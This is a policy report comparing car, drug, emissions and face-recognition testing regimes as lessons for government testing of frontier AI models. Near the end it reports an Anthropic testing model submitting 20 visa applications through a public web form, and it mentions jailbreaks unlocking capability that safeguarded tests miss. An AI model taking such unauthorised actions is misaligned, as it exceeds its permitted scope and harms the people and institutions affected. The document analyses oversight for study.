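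Having two testers is useful even when they study the same kind of crash. NHTSA took six cars that the Institute had rated good in side crashes and ran them sideways into a pole. The dummy's head injury reading stayed below the legal limit of 1,000 in four of them, but reached 3,464 in the Honda Pilot and 5,694 in the Nissan Quest. The Institute's ratings were still correct for its own test, which hit the cars with a moving barrier shaped like the front of another vehicle. A buyer who saw only one of the two results would have had a misleading picture of the Pilot and the Quest.

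No statute requires either organisation to continue, so each could stop or change direction more easily than NHTSA could. But the voluntary programmes have sometimes moved faster. Euro NCAP tested how cars injure pedestrians from its first round in 1997. NHTSA decided to do so only in November 2024, and it adopted most of the European methods, including the injury limits, according to its *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* on pedestrian protection. NHTSA published its first pedestrian results almost two years later.

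### The delayed American upgrade

NHTSA introduced the present star calculation for model year 2011, one year later than planned. Work on its replacement has taken much longer. NHTSA (2015) announced plans for new frontal and side dummies, matching injury curves, and tests of technology that helps drivers avoid crashes. In November 2021 Congress ordered the Secretary of Transportation to finish that upgrade within a year.

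NHTSA made its decisions in November and December 2024, two years after the deadline, and left much of the 2015 plan undone. It added pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance technologies, including automatic braking for pedestrians and systems that keep a car in its lane. The new dummies remained on a list of possible later changes, NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations*, which ran to 2028.

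The additions were due to start with model year 2026. In April 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents nearly all major carmakers, asked for at least a year's delay, and that September NHTSA agreed to one model year, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The Alliance's best argument was that NHTSA had not yet published its procedures for the pedestrian tests, which made it hard for carmakers to prepare. The Alliance also objected to rating cars only as pass or fail, because buyers could not tell a narrow pass from an excellent one.

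In its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), NHTSA accepted the point about procedures and said it needed time to fix errors in its own tests. It saw some value in comparative ratings but would not wait for them. It also did not think that most cars should be able to pass from the start, since the programme was "a consumer information program, not a compliance program".

Vice's *Unsafe at Many Speeds* blames politics for much of the programme's slowness. NHTSA must consult the public and then revise its plans, which usually takes longer than one presidential term. A new administration may then drop what the last one started. This explanation fits the history from 2015 to 2024 well, but it fits the 2025 delay less well because the Trump administration postponed the Biden administration's additions without cancelling them.

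NHTSA published its first pedestrian test results on 18 September 2026. *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from 10 makers met the agency's criteria. The tests fire dummy heads at the bonnet and windscreen, and dummy legs at the bumper and the front edge of the bonnet.

More delay is likely elsewhere in the programme. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed changing its ten-year plan and dropping two old tests, one of which uses sharp steering to see whether a car tips up. According to *USA*, a bulletin from the testing company TÜV Rheinland, the agency's reason was that both tests had achieved their purpose. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of the same proposal, lists a two-year delay to the new crash ratings and the redesigned price sticker. Until the new ratings arrive, NHTSA will keep comparing new cars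 with the average car of 2008.

Legal standards can also be delayed. In November 2026, NHTSA moved to give carmakers two more years to comply with a rule that will require automatic emergency braking (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Meanwhile, buyers who want automatic braking can look for it in the ratings.

### When the agency does not buy the car

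NHTSA relies more on the companies for the newer parts of the programme. It awards a checkmark for a driver-assistance system when the maker attests that its car passes the agency's test. Makers also submit declarations to get credit for pedestrian results, and the public ratings page has a label for cars whose makers have not submitted one. NHTSA did not say in its September announcement how many of the 102 successful models it had tested itself.

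This is close to the self-certification that NHTSA rejected for star ratings in 2008. It lets the agency cover many more models, including cars that have just gone on sale. However, a company can now avoid a bad pedestrian result by not submitting one, but it can't stop NHTSA from buying its car and crashing it into a wall. A buyer on the website may not realise how different the two kinds of evidence are.

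Open-market testing is hardest for cars that are not yet on sale. Since the late 1980s, NHTSA has partly addressed this with an optional programme in which a maker can request an early test of a new or redesigned model. The agency controls the method, so the maker can't improve the score by running the test its own way, but it can choose to request a test only when it expects a good result. The test car must also match the ones customers will buy, and a hand-built prototype might be stronger or weaker than production cars.

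A tester without legal powers has to wait until a car goes on sale, unless the maker volunteers it earlier. European governments can check a car against their minimum standards before then, because a maker needs official approval to sell a new type of car there. The United States relies on makers to certify their own cars and on recalls, and its star ratings usually come after sales begin.

The wait for crash-test results is tolerable. Nissan built the test Murano in January 2025, and the laboratory finished its report on 30 June. People who bought a Murano in the meantime did not have the result, but the same design would stay on sale for years, so most buyers could still consult the report. A frontier model may be replaced sooner. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI published its assessment of the next version in September.

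## Drug regulators: published reviews of the companies' own trials

The FDA must judge a company's trials of a new medicine before American pharmacies can sell it, whereas a new car may be on sale for months before it gets a crash rating. The agency reads the company's account of the trials and also obtains and reanalyses the underlying data.

### From trial plan to decision

Before a company first tests a new drug on people in the United States, it files its plan with the FDA and waits 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. For a large late-stage trial, the plan names the primary endpoint, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeded. The company also sets out how it will analyse that outcome.

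Filing the plan in advance matters because a trial produces many measurements, and some may look good by chance. If a company compares a useless drug with a placebo on 20 independent outcomes, and counts as an effect any difference that chance would produce only 5% of the time, the probability of finding at least one apparent effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reviewer who has the original plan can see whether the company later changed its endpoint.

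After the trials, the company submits an application with data on each patient in the main studies, and complete case forms for patients who died or who dropped out because of side effects. The company must also include any other information it has that is relevant to safety and effectiveness, favorable or not. The FDA spends up to 60 days checking whether the application is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the FDA sends the company a refuse-to-file letter.

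FDA statisticians then rerun the main analyses from the patient records and try different assumptions. A drug can look effective only because the patients it failed to help stopped coming to the clinic, so a statistician may check whether the benefit remains under a more pessimistic assumption about those patients. Medical reviewers examine deaths and side effects and weigh them against the benefit. Inspectors visit some trial sites to compare the submitted data with the original records.

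For difficult cases, the FDA can call an advisory committee of outside experts, who usually discuss the drug in public and vote. The agency does not have to follow the vote. These meetings have long been an exception to the secrecy of pending applications. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the FDA's commissioner could release a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data for an open committee session.

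Under the rules in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the FDA has 180 days to finish its review and send either an approval letter or a complete response letter, which lists the reasons it can't approve the drug in its present form. In practice, a standard review of a new drug takes longer, because the FDA aims for ten months after the initial check, under an agreement with the companies whose fees help pay for its work. A company that receives a complete response letter can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing.

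The FDA's reanalysis is especially important when there is only one trial. Of the 46 novel drugs the agency approved in 2017, 19 depended on a single trial, according to *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017* (Kaplan, Koong and Irvin, 2023).

### Why companies hand over their data

In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 people, Congress first required companies to show the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Under that law, a company could start selling the drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. In 1962 Congress amended the law, now section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code, to require companies to get the FDA's approval and to show that the drug worked.

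The 1962 change made companies bear the consequences of missing evidence. An investigator who suspects a firm of hiding data normally has to find out what exists, demand it and perhaps go to court. The FDA can legally refuse to approve a drug because it lacks information. The company loses sales every month that approval is delayed, while the agency loses nothing by waiting. Companies therefore give the FDA patient records that they would probably refuse to give a journalist, a rival or a university. CAISI has no comparable power over AI developers, who give it early access to their models voluntarily.

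The FDA does have to justify a final refusal. Under eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*, it must offer the company a hearing on whether there are grounds for denying approval. Few disputes reach a hearing, because a company can usually do better by running another trial or negotiating.

The FDA's power to approve or reject a drug is less useful when the trial is badly designed. The agency advises on design, but the company decides which patients to study and what to compare the drug with. Reanalyzing the data can expose a wrong calculation or a fragile result, but it can't answer a question the trial wasn't designed to address, such as how the drug compares with an older, cheaper one.

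### What the law makes public after approval

A regulator with the power to get data may have no duty to publish anything. For years the FDA's standard public account of an approval was the Summary Basis of Approval. Under the regulations copied in HuffPost's *Federal law re FDA submissions*, either the FDA or the applicant could prepare it from the applicant's summary of its application. So the company may have drafted the official explanation of why its drug deserved approval. The FDA also released its reviewers' reports on request, and later posted many of them online, but without a general legal deadline.

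The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the FDA to post the approval file, which the law calls the action package, within 30 days of approving a drug whose active ingredient is new. For other drugs, the 30 days start only when the agency receives a third request for the file under the freedom of information law. The file includes the FDA's own documents from the review and a summary review, which the agency should post within 48 hours of approval unless the summary needs redacting.

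Two lesser-known clauses of the Act make these files much more useful. One requires the summary to record disagreements with the company and within the review team, and to explain how the agency resolved them. The other bars both reviewers and managers from changing a scientific review once it is final, so a senior official can overrule a reviewer only by adding another document to the file.

The FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before it posts a file, and it does not publish the patient records, so outsiders can read its reanalysis but usually can't repeat it. A good review document still meets the test of "enough method for outsiders to judge", though a crash-test report is easier for an engineer to judge.

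### A disagreement in print: aducanumab

The review of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows how frank such reviews can be. Biogen ran two identically designed trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with just over 1,600 patients. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. When the company added data collected after the interim cut-off, the high dose seemed to have worked in EMERGE but not in ENGAGE.

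The primary endpoint was an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning, on which higher scores are worse. The table gives the difference from placebo after 78 weeks, so a negative number means a slower decline.

| Trial | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| EMERGE | −0.26 (15% slower) | −0.39 (22% slower) |
| ENGAGE | −0.18 (12% slower) | +0.03 (2% faster) |

Only the high-dose result in EMERGE was statistically significant, and Biogen argued that this was the more reliable result. Partway through the trials, the company had raised the high dose for patients with a certain gene variant. ENGAGE had recruited faster, so fewer of its patients received the full dose for long. Biogen also attributed the difference partly to a few ENGAGE patients whose disease progressed unusually quickly.

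The FDA's statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, rejected the argument. Biogen had devised its explanation after seeing the results, and relied on subgroups chosen then. Massie concluded that the company had one positive trial at best and another that contradicted it. The low-dose results give some support to his scepticism. If ENGAGE failed because patients received too little of the drug, the high-dose group would be expected to do better than the low-dose group. It did slightly worse, although chance could explain a difference that small.

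The FDA's clinical reviewers sided with Biogen. Before the advisory committee met in November 2020, the agency released a briefing document it had written jointly with the company and attached Massie's critical review as an appendix. The committee voted on whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the eleven voting members said no and the other was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab anyway, on different grounds. The drug cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, and the agency considered this reasonably likely to help patients.

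Publication did not prevent a doubtful approval, but it let every doctor and insurer read the best case against it, written by someone who had seen the patient-level data. AI has no reliable equivalent, because developers decide whether to include a government tester's criticism in their system cards.

### Rejection letters

Until 2025 the FDA published almost nothing about applications that it had not approved. Section 314.430 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) barred it from disclosing even the existence of an application before approval unless that was already public. Even then, the FDA kept the data secret, apart from a summary it could release for an advisory committee. The rules made the data available after a final refusal, once the company had exhausted its appeals, but a complete response letter is not a final refusal. The law firm Hogan Lovells has pointed out that a company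 could be rejected, fix the faults and resubmit without the public ever knowing.

About 37% of drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) received a complete response letter in the 2018–2022 review cycle, according to *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025).

Companies could describe their letters in public as they liked. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 reasons for withholding approval, and the companies had mentioned 93 of them, about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. The FDA says companies left out its requests for a new safety or effectiveness trial about 40% of the time. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching press releases mentioned this. Only the FDA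 could have done this study, because nobody else had the letters.

On 10 July 2025, the FDA put more than 200 letters into a public database and called this "radical transparency". All the letters concerned drugs the agency had since approved, and the vast majority were already in the posted approval files, according to *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025).

On 4 September, the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), this was the first time the public could read such letters for drugs that the agency had not gone on to approve.

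Some companies objected. Capricor Therapeutics, which makes a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, complained that the FDA had published its rejection letter without warning and had misinterpreted the company's data, Fierce Biotech reported. A fair criticism is that a rejection letter gives only the agency's side, without the company's reply or the full reviews that come with an approval. Before September 2025, however, readers usually had to rely on the company's own account of a rejection.

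In April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company. Dickos and Butler (2026) set out the petition's case in *CRL Release Update*. The firm had counted 127 published letters for unapproved applications. At least 36 concerned applications that had not been public before, and releasing those appears to directly contradict the FDA's own regulation. The firm also argued that rivals could learn for free from mistakes that had delayed the applicant by months and cost it a great deal of money. The FDA had promoted much the same effect as a benefit, because it wanted other developers to avoid those mistakes. The two sides mostly agree about the effects of publication but disagree about whether it is fair.

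The petition's more modest request was that the FDA notify a company before publishing its rejection letter, so that the company could contest the redactions, in court if necessary. The agency already gives companies that opportunity when someone requests potentially confidential records under the freedom of information law. Doing the same for rejection letters would slow publication and create more work, but it would also catch some mistakes.

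The FDA stopped posting letters that month. It confirmed the pause only in July, and within days it released 14 more letters and told Fierce Biotech that it would keep publishing them. Most of the 14 were about product quality and factories, according to PharmaVoice. Some earlier letters had been more revealing. One showed that what Corcept Therapeutics had told investors about a rejection differed from what the FDA had written.

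Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* that the agency also planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. This looks like a partial concession to the petitioners, since the FDA would have less need for a new rule if the old one clearly allowed the releases. That same month, the FDA repeated its commitment to disclosure in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026).

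On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs of a second pause. Any pause was short. The FDA rejected Summit Therapeutics' lung-cancer drug ivonescimab on 13 November and rejected Capricor's therapy for the second time a week later. Both letters were on its website by 2 December, *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026) reported. Summit had told investors that the FDA wanted a statistically significant survival benefit, and that no approved treatment for these patients had shown one. Its shares fell 10% the next morning, according to *The FDA declined to approve one of biotech's most closely watched cancer* (MarketWatch, 2026). Within three weeks, investors could compare Summit's account with the letter.

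A shortage of staff may threaten the practice as much as lawsuits do. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner who had favoured releasing the rejection letters, later wrote that he dropped the idea because redacting them would take too many people, not because industry objected. Congress set a deadline for releasing approval files, so the FDA has to find the staff for them. The rejection letters have no legal deadline, so the FDA can put them off, as it did for almost three months in 2026.

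### Europe publishes refusals and trial reports

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union, and the European Commission decides whether to approve them. Teams from two member states normally lead each assessment. They have usually worked from the company's analyses and detailed trial reports, and the EMA began piloting the analysis of raw patient data only in 2022. The FDA routinely reanalyses the data, so its reviews are a more independent check.

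Europe has been more open about unsuccessful applications. EU law requires the EMA to publish an assessment report for each medicine it recommends, with commercially confidential information removed. The law also requires that the reasons for refusals be made public, as well as any existing assessment when a company withdraws its application. In December 2021, the EMA's expert committee recommended against approving aducanumab. Biogen withdrew the application the next year, but Europeans could still read the agency's objections. Worst Pills, Best Pills News, an American consumer newsletter, said that the FDA seemed to be following the EMA's example when it began releasing its own rejections.

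In October 2014 the EMA adopted a policy of publishing the companies' clinical reports themselves, and the first appeared in October 2016. The reports describe a trial's methods and results in far more detail than a journal article, often over thousands of pages. The company proposes redactions, the EMA decides which to accept, and anyone who registers can read the reports online. The policy also provided for releasing anonymised patient-level data later, but the EMA has not begun to do so.

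The EMA suspended the policy in December 2018 to cut its workload, as Britain's departure from the EU forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for Covid-19 medicines and restarted more generally in September 2023, beginning with medicines that contain new active substances. The assessment reports also took staff time, but they continued throughout. The law required them, whereas the policy was the EMA's own and the agency could suspend it.

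In 2018 the FDA began a similar but voluntary pilot, inviting companies to let it publish parts of their clinical reports after it approved their drugs. Only one company, Janssen, took part, and the agency ended the pilot in 2020.

Europeans can also ask the EMA for a document under the EU's general law on access to documents, and a request of this kind led to the main court ruling. PTC Therapeutics had won conditional approval for ataluren, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Another drug company asked the EMA for a report on one of the drug's clinical trials, and the agency decided to release it with a few redactions. PTC sued, arguing that the EMA should presume all trial reports confidential in full, without having to look for particular secrets in each one.

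PTC lost in the EU's General Court in 2018 and again on appeal in January 2020. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*, the Court of Justice held that the EMA did not have to apply any such presumption. A company that wants a passage withheld must explain how releasing it would specifically and actually harm its commercial interests, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable rather than hypothetical. PTC had mostly objected to releasing the report as a whole, which the court found too general.

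The ruling still allowed companies to keep some information secret, but required them to justify each passage they wanted withheld. By contrast, the American regulation on pending applications keeps information secret by default and allows disclosure only in exceptional cases.

### Failures that stay out of sight

An agency that publishes only approvals can mislead people even if every document it releases is accurate. Suppose ten companies test similar drugs and one succeeds. A doctor who can read only the file on the successful drug will think better of all ten drugs than the evidence justifies, and an eleventh company may repeat a trial that has already failed.

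There is a reasonable case for keeping rejections of new drugs private, but it does not cover drugs already on sale. Nobody can buy a rejected new drug, so no patient needs a warning about it, and publicity might discourage the company from fixing a promising treatment. However, companies often apply to add a new use to an approved drug, and American doctors may legally prescribe it for that use whether or not the FDA agrees. If the agency finds the evidence inadequate and doesn't publish that finding, doctors may go on prescribing the drug for that use without knowing what the agency concluded.

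Even with the release of complete response letters, some information about unapproved drugs and uses remains unpublished. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* examined 103 of the letters that the FDA sends when an application is too incomplete to review, including applications for new uses. Companies had disclosed 16 of the letters and about 5% of the reasons in them, and the FDA is generally barred from disclosing the rest while the application remains unapproved. If a company abandons a drug before applying for approval, the FDA has no letter to release.

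In Canada, the public may learn little when a company withdraws its application for a new drug. Between December 2015 and the end of 2022, Health Canada considered 272 new drugs and did not approve 15 of them. Companies had withdrawn their applications for nearly all of the 15, usually after Health Canada found deficiencies in the data. *New drug submissions in Canada* found that the regulator generally gave few or no details. The sponsor of one of these drugs, ataluren, applied twice, and Health Canada published no explanation of why the sponsor withdrew the second application.

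Confidential pre-deployment tests of AI can hide failures in a similar way. When a government tester finds a fault and the developer fixes it without disclosing it publicly, outsiders don't know to check rival models for the same fault.

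## Spot checks and voluntary tests: car emissions and face recognition

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the United States, it needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the car meets the limits on air pollution. The company runs the tests itself, and the EPA repeats some of them in its own laboratory. This is cheaper than testing every model, and it lets the agency compare some of the company's results with its own.

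### How the EPA checks the makers' tests

Makers certify their vehicles in test groups, which are sets of models with similar engines and pollution controls. In a confirmatory test, the EPA repeats a test the maker has already run and reported. According to *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, a page on the reference site TransportPolicy, the agency has recently done this for about 15% of test groups. It picks 10% of all groups at random and targets another 5%, mostly models with new technology or a new design.

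Carmakers can't refuse an EPA test. Under the federal regulation in CustomsMobile's *Confirmatory certification testing*, the EPA may require a company to deliver its test vehicles to any place the agency chooses, or to provide equipment for a test at the company's own site. According to the copy of the rule at J. J. Keller Compliance Network, the EPA can also move adjustable engine settings anywhere within their physical range, so a car may have to pass on settings its maker would not have picked.

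The EPA's result then replaces the maker's as the official one. If that result is over the limit, the maker can ask for a retest, but a car that fails again does not get its certificate.

The EPA publishes both carmakers' test results and its own. Its annual spreadsheets have a row for each test, giving the model, the measurements and whether the maker or the EPA ran it. The agency also posts results from tests that makers must run on cars already in use, in a file called *Manufacturer-Run In-Use Testing Program Data*. It removes confidential business information from that file but otherwise leaves the figures as the makers sent them.

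Confirmatory tests can catch a maker whose figures are wrong. In 2012, after drivers complained about fuel consumption, the EPA tested Hyundai and Kia cars and got worse results than the companies had reported. The companies lowered the fuel economy ratings of about 900,000 cars they had already sold in the United States, and in 2014 they agreed to a civil penalty of $100 million. The government alleged that they had picked favourable results instead of averaging many tests.

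### Why the checks missed Volkswagen

Volkswagen's figures accurately showed that its diesel cars met the limits in the official test. In that test, a driver runs the car on rollers, following a second-by-second schedule of speeds that the EPA publishes. From model year 2009, Volkswagen's engine software used the steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect when the car was being tested. The software, legally known as a defeat device, ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

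More checks of the same kind would not have helped, because the cars would have passed every time. If Volkswagen had certified just one group of diesels in each of the seven model years to 2015, and the EPA had checked a random 10% of groups each year, the chance of at least one check on those diesels would have been 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. The real chance was probably higher, because Volkswagen certified several groups a year and the EPA paid extra attention to new technology.

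Taking cars from customers, as NHTSA does in effect when it buys from dealers, would not have helped either. The new cars that the EPA tests generally belong to their makers. The agency also borrows about 150 cars a year from private owners to see whether their pollution controls last, according to EPA's *Private Vehicle Testing*, but it tests those on rollers too.

The evidence came from a research non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, which expected diesel cars to be cleaner on American roads than on European ones and wanted measurements to show it. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who fitted portable analysers to three diesel cars and drove them in ordinary traffic, taking one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen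 Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 mostly stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens passed the official test at a California government laboratory, so their high road emissions were probably not caused by a fault in those particular cars.

The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and that December it began recalling almost 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator then ran one part of the official test's driving schedule over and over, and found that nitrogen oxide emissions kept rising even in a car with the update.

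Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, only after the EPA and California had refused to certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation of the results. The EPA's first notice of violation covered about 482,000 American cars, and Volkswagen put the worldwide total at 11 million. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. The on-road measurements had raised the question, but regulators got the answer by withholding approval, a power the FDA also has over drug companies.

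A week after it announced the violations, the EPA told all carmakers that it would add tests under conditions drivers might reasonably meet in normal use, but it would not tell them what the tests were. The new tests led the EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler in January 2017 of failing to disclose software that raised emissions from about 104,000 diesel vehicles. That September, the European Union began requiring on-road tests with portable instruments for new types of car.

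### Face-recognition tests that companies enter by choice

NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, makes its face-recognition tests hard to prepare for by keeping the test data secret. Developers send compiled software to NIST, which runs it on government photographs the developers never see. No law requires them to take part. In his June 2026 slides, *Face Recognition*, Grother, the NIST scientist who has long led this work, describes the tests as free, public and open to developers worldwide. The tests do not certify products or decide what the government buys.

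Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the software reports a match. A false positive is a match between photos of two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so either error rate means little without the other.

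NIST's best-known study of this software compared results by race, age and sex. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry according to NIST. The tests used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, from American mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings.

False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. These rates were highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and lowest for Eastern Europeans, in tests with the good-quality photographs from immigration applications. A number of algorithms from China instead had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. False negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three.

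The consequences of an error depend on how people use the software. When it compares a traveller with a passport photo, a false negative may only mean that the traveller has to try again. But a false positive in a police search of a database for a suspect can put an innocent person on the list of possible matches. In searches of an FBI mugshot database, NIST found higher false positive rates for African American women, though some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable differences between groups.

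Grother and colleagues published more than 1,200 pages of charts with results for each face recognition algorithm, so a police force could look up the one it was considering. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools its results, so a buyer cannot look up a particular model. However, the face recognition algorithms tested may match the products on sale less closely than crash-tested cars do, because developers may submit prototypes. Grother and colleagues also advised owners to test their own systems on their own images.

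NIST still publishes such comparisons. Its page *FRTE Demographics* lists each algorithm's highest and lowest false positive rates across demographic groups. Grother's 2026 slides show results for one Innovatrics algorithm at a threshold meant to give 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons overall. Among men aged 20 to 35, the false match rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland and about 1 in 1,600 when both were born in Vietnam. Innovatrics is among the most accurate developers in the tests, and it accepts having this fifteen-fold difference published under its name.

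Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported a pause in NIST's tests in August 2025, but NIST was publishing results again by January 2026. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that in March the one-to-one test, which compares pairs of photos, covered more than 350 algorithms. That September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the differences between demographic groups remained.

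In October, NIST tightened the entry requirements for its test of how well face recognition products search a whole database. New participants must first reach a minimum accuracy on pairs of photos (Singal 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). One drawback is that buyers won't see database-search results for newcomers that miss the minimum, although those may be the products they most need a warning about.

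### Agreeing to publication before the test

A company that enters NIST's face-recognition tests agrees to have its results published before it knows its score. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), the company cannot enter anonymously, and NIST will publish all the results with the company's name. The company can withdraw without a public record only until NIST receives its software. NIST has since renamed the tests but says in *Face Technology Evaluations* that the procedures for taking part are unchanged.

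In return, NIST treats the company's software as confidential business information, uses it only for the agreed test and won't pass it to anyone else without permission. The company may advertise its results if it states that they are not an endorsement.

NIST normally accepts one submission from a developer every four months, partly to slow down developers who tune their software to the test data, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It also publishes every result, so a company can't try several versions and reveal only the best. NHTSA feared carmakers would do this when it decided against letting them certify their own star ratings.

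Much less is public about the terms on which AI developers give CAISI their models. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that Anthropic and OpenAI would provide major models before and after release, and that the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. In May 2026, NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It said their purposes were to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements and keep the government informed. Neither announcement mentions publishing results, though the agreements themselves may cover it.

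NIST has sometimes left the companies to tell the public what its AI tests achieved. In September 2025, it said that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security because of CAISI's work, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for the details (NIST, 2025).

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government in September 2026, The Information reported. The administration still refused to release key documents on its separate testing framework. By contrast, anyone can read the four-page face-recognition agreement online.

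### Why face-recognition companies accept being named

Vendors probably take the tests because customers ask for the scores. Biometric Update, a trade news site, says vendors need a NIST evaluation to compete for many public and private contracts, some of which explicitly require one. Vendors may lose sales if they stay out, and they can advertise good results. In September 2025, for example, ROC (2025) used its NIST results to promote itself as the leading American maker of face-recognition software.

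Buyers would also struggle to produce these scores themselves. A tester needs millions of comparisons, and reliable records of who is in each photograph, to measure an error that happens once in a million comparisons. NIST gets its photographs from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. A company choosing an AI model has less need of a government score, because it can try the model on its own work and consult several private rankings. CAISI's tests of whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks are harder to replace, but few customers choose a model based on those results.

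Competition adds to the pressure to enter. If buyers know that any vendor can enter for free, they may suspect that a vendor who stays out expects to do badly. Vendors slightly better than the worst then gain by entering, which makes the remaining absentees look worse, and so on down the ranking. Economists call this unravelling. As expected, middling vendors do enter. Iris ID placed no higher than 112th when it joined the one-to-one test in March 2026. A poor score also matters less to a company that can submit a better version four months later.

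Frontier AI has only a few leading developers, so each has more bargaining power. NIST would lose little if one of 99 face-recognition developers dropped out, but if OpenAI or Anthropic stopped cooperating, CAISI would lose early access to some of the models it most needs to test. CAISI therefore has a reason to avoid terms that a developer dislikes, even if the developer never threatens to leave.

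Face-recognition scores also do little to help criminals. An impostor might learn which algorithm is more likely to confuse two elderly men, but would still have to find a convincing lookalike. A report on an AI model's safeguards could help an attacker much more if it described a working jailbreak, but a tester can publish scores without such details, as CAISI and AISI did for cyberattack tasks.

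In a 2016 test of face recognition on child-exploitation images, NIST made an exception and allowed developers to participate anonymously, with some qualifications. It said it wanted to help them improve in any way it could. The small market for such software is a more likely reason for the exception than a fear of helping criminals, who would have found these scores no more useful than those from NIST's ordinary tests. Because the market was small, companies had less to gain from a good public score, and NIST could not count on them to enter.

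## Legal powers to obtain frontier AI models for testing

A government tester can get a frontier model through public access, consent or compulsion. With public access, the tester uses the model as any customer or downloader would. With consent, the developer agrees to provide the model. With compulsion, the tester has a legal power to demand the model, and the developer faces a penalty for refusing. NHTSA relies on public access for its star ratings, while the FDA's power over approvals works much like compulsion. CAISI and AISI have relied on consent for most of their work on closed models.

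### What each route lets a tester see

The usefulness of a test depends partly on which version of the model the tester gets.

| Version of the model | Public access | Consent | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, as customers use it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Released, with some safeguards off | Usually only with open weights | If the developer agrees | If the law covers it |
| Not yet released | No | If the developer agrees | If the law covers it |
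| Used only inside the company | No | If the developer agrees | If the law covers it |

The released version is the right one for testing safeguards, because that is the version criminals can use. But refusals lower its scores on ability tests, so anyone who later finds a jailbreak will have a more capable model than the tests suggested. For a closed model, only the developer can supply a version with some safeguards turned off.

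The developer of a closed model can also watch tests run through public access, and it can close an account that is repeatedly used to ask about viruses.

An unreleased model is worth testing because the developer can still fix it or delay the launch. Even a model that only the developer's staff use can do harm outside the company if it has internet access. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), Anthropic told the State Department in October 2026 that one of its testing models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. The department processed none of them. Outsiders probably couldn't have tested that model without Anthropic's help.

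### CAISI's agreements with developers

By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

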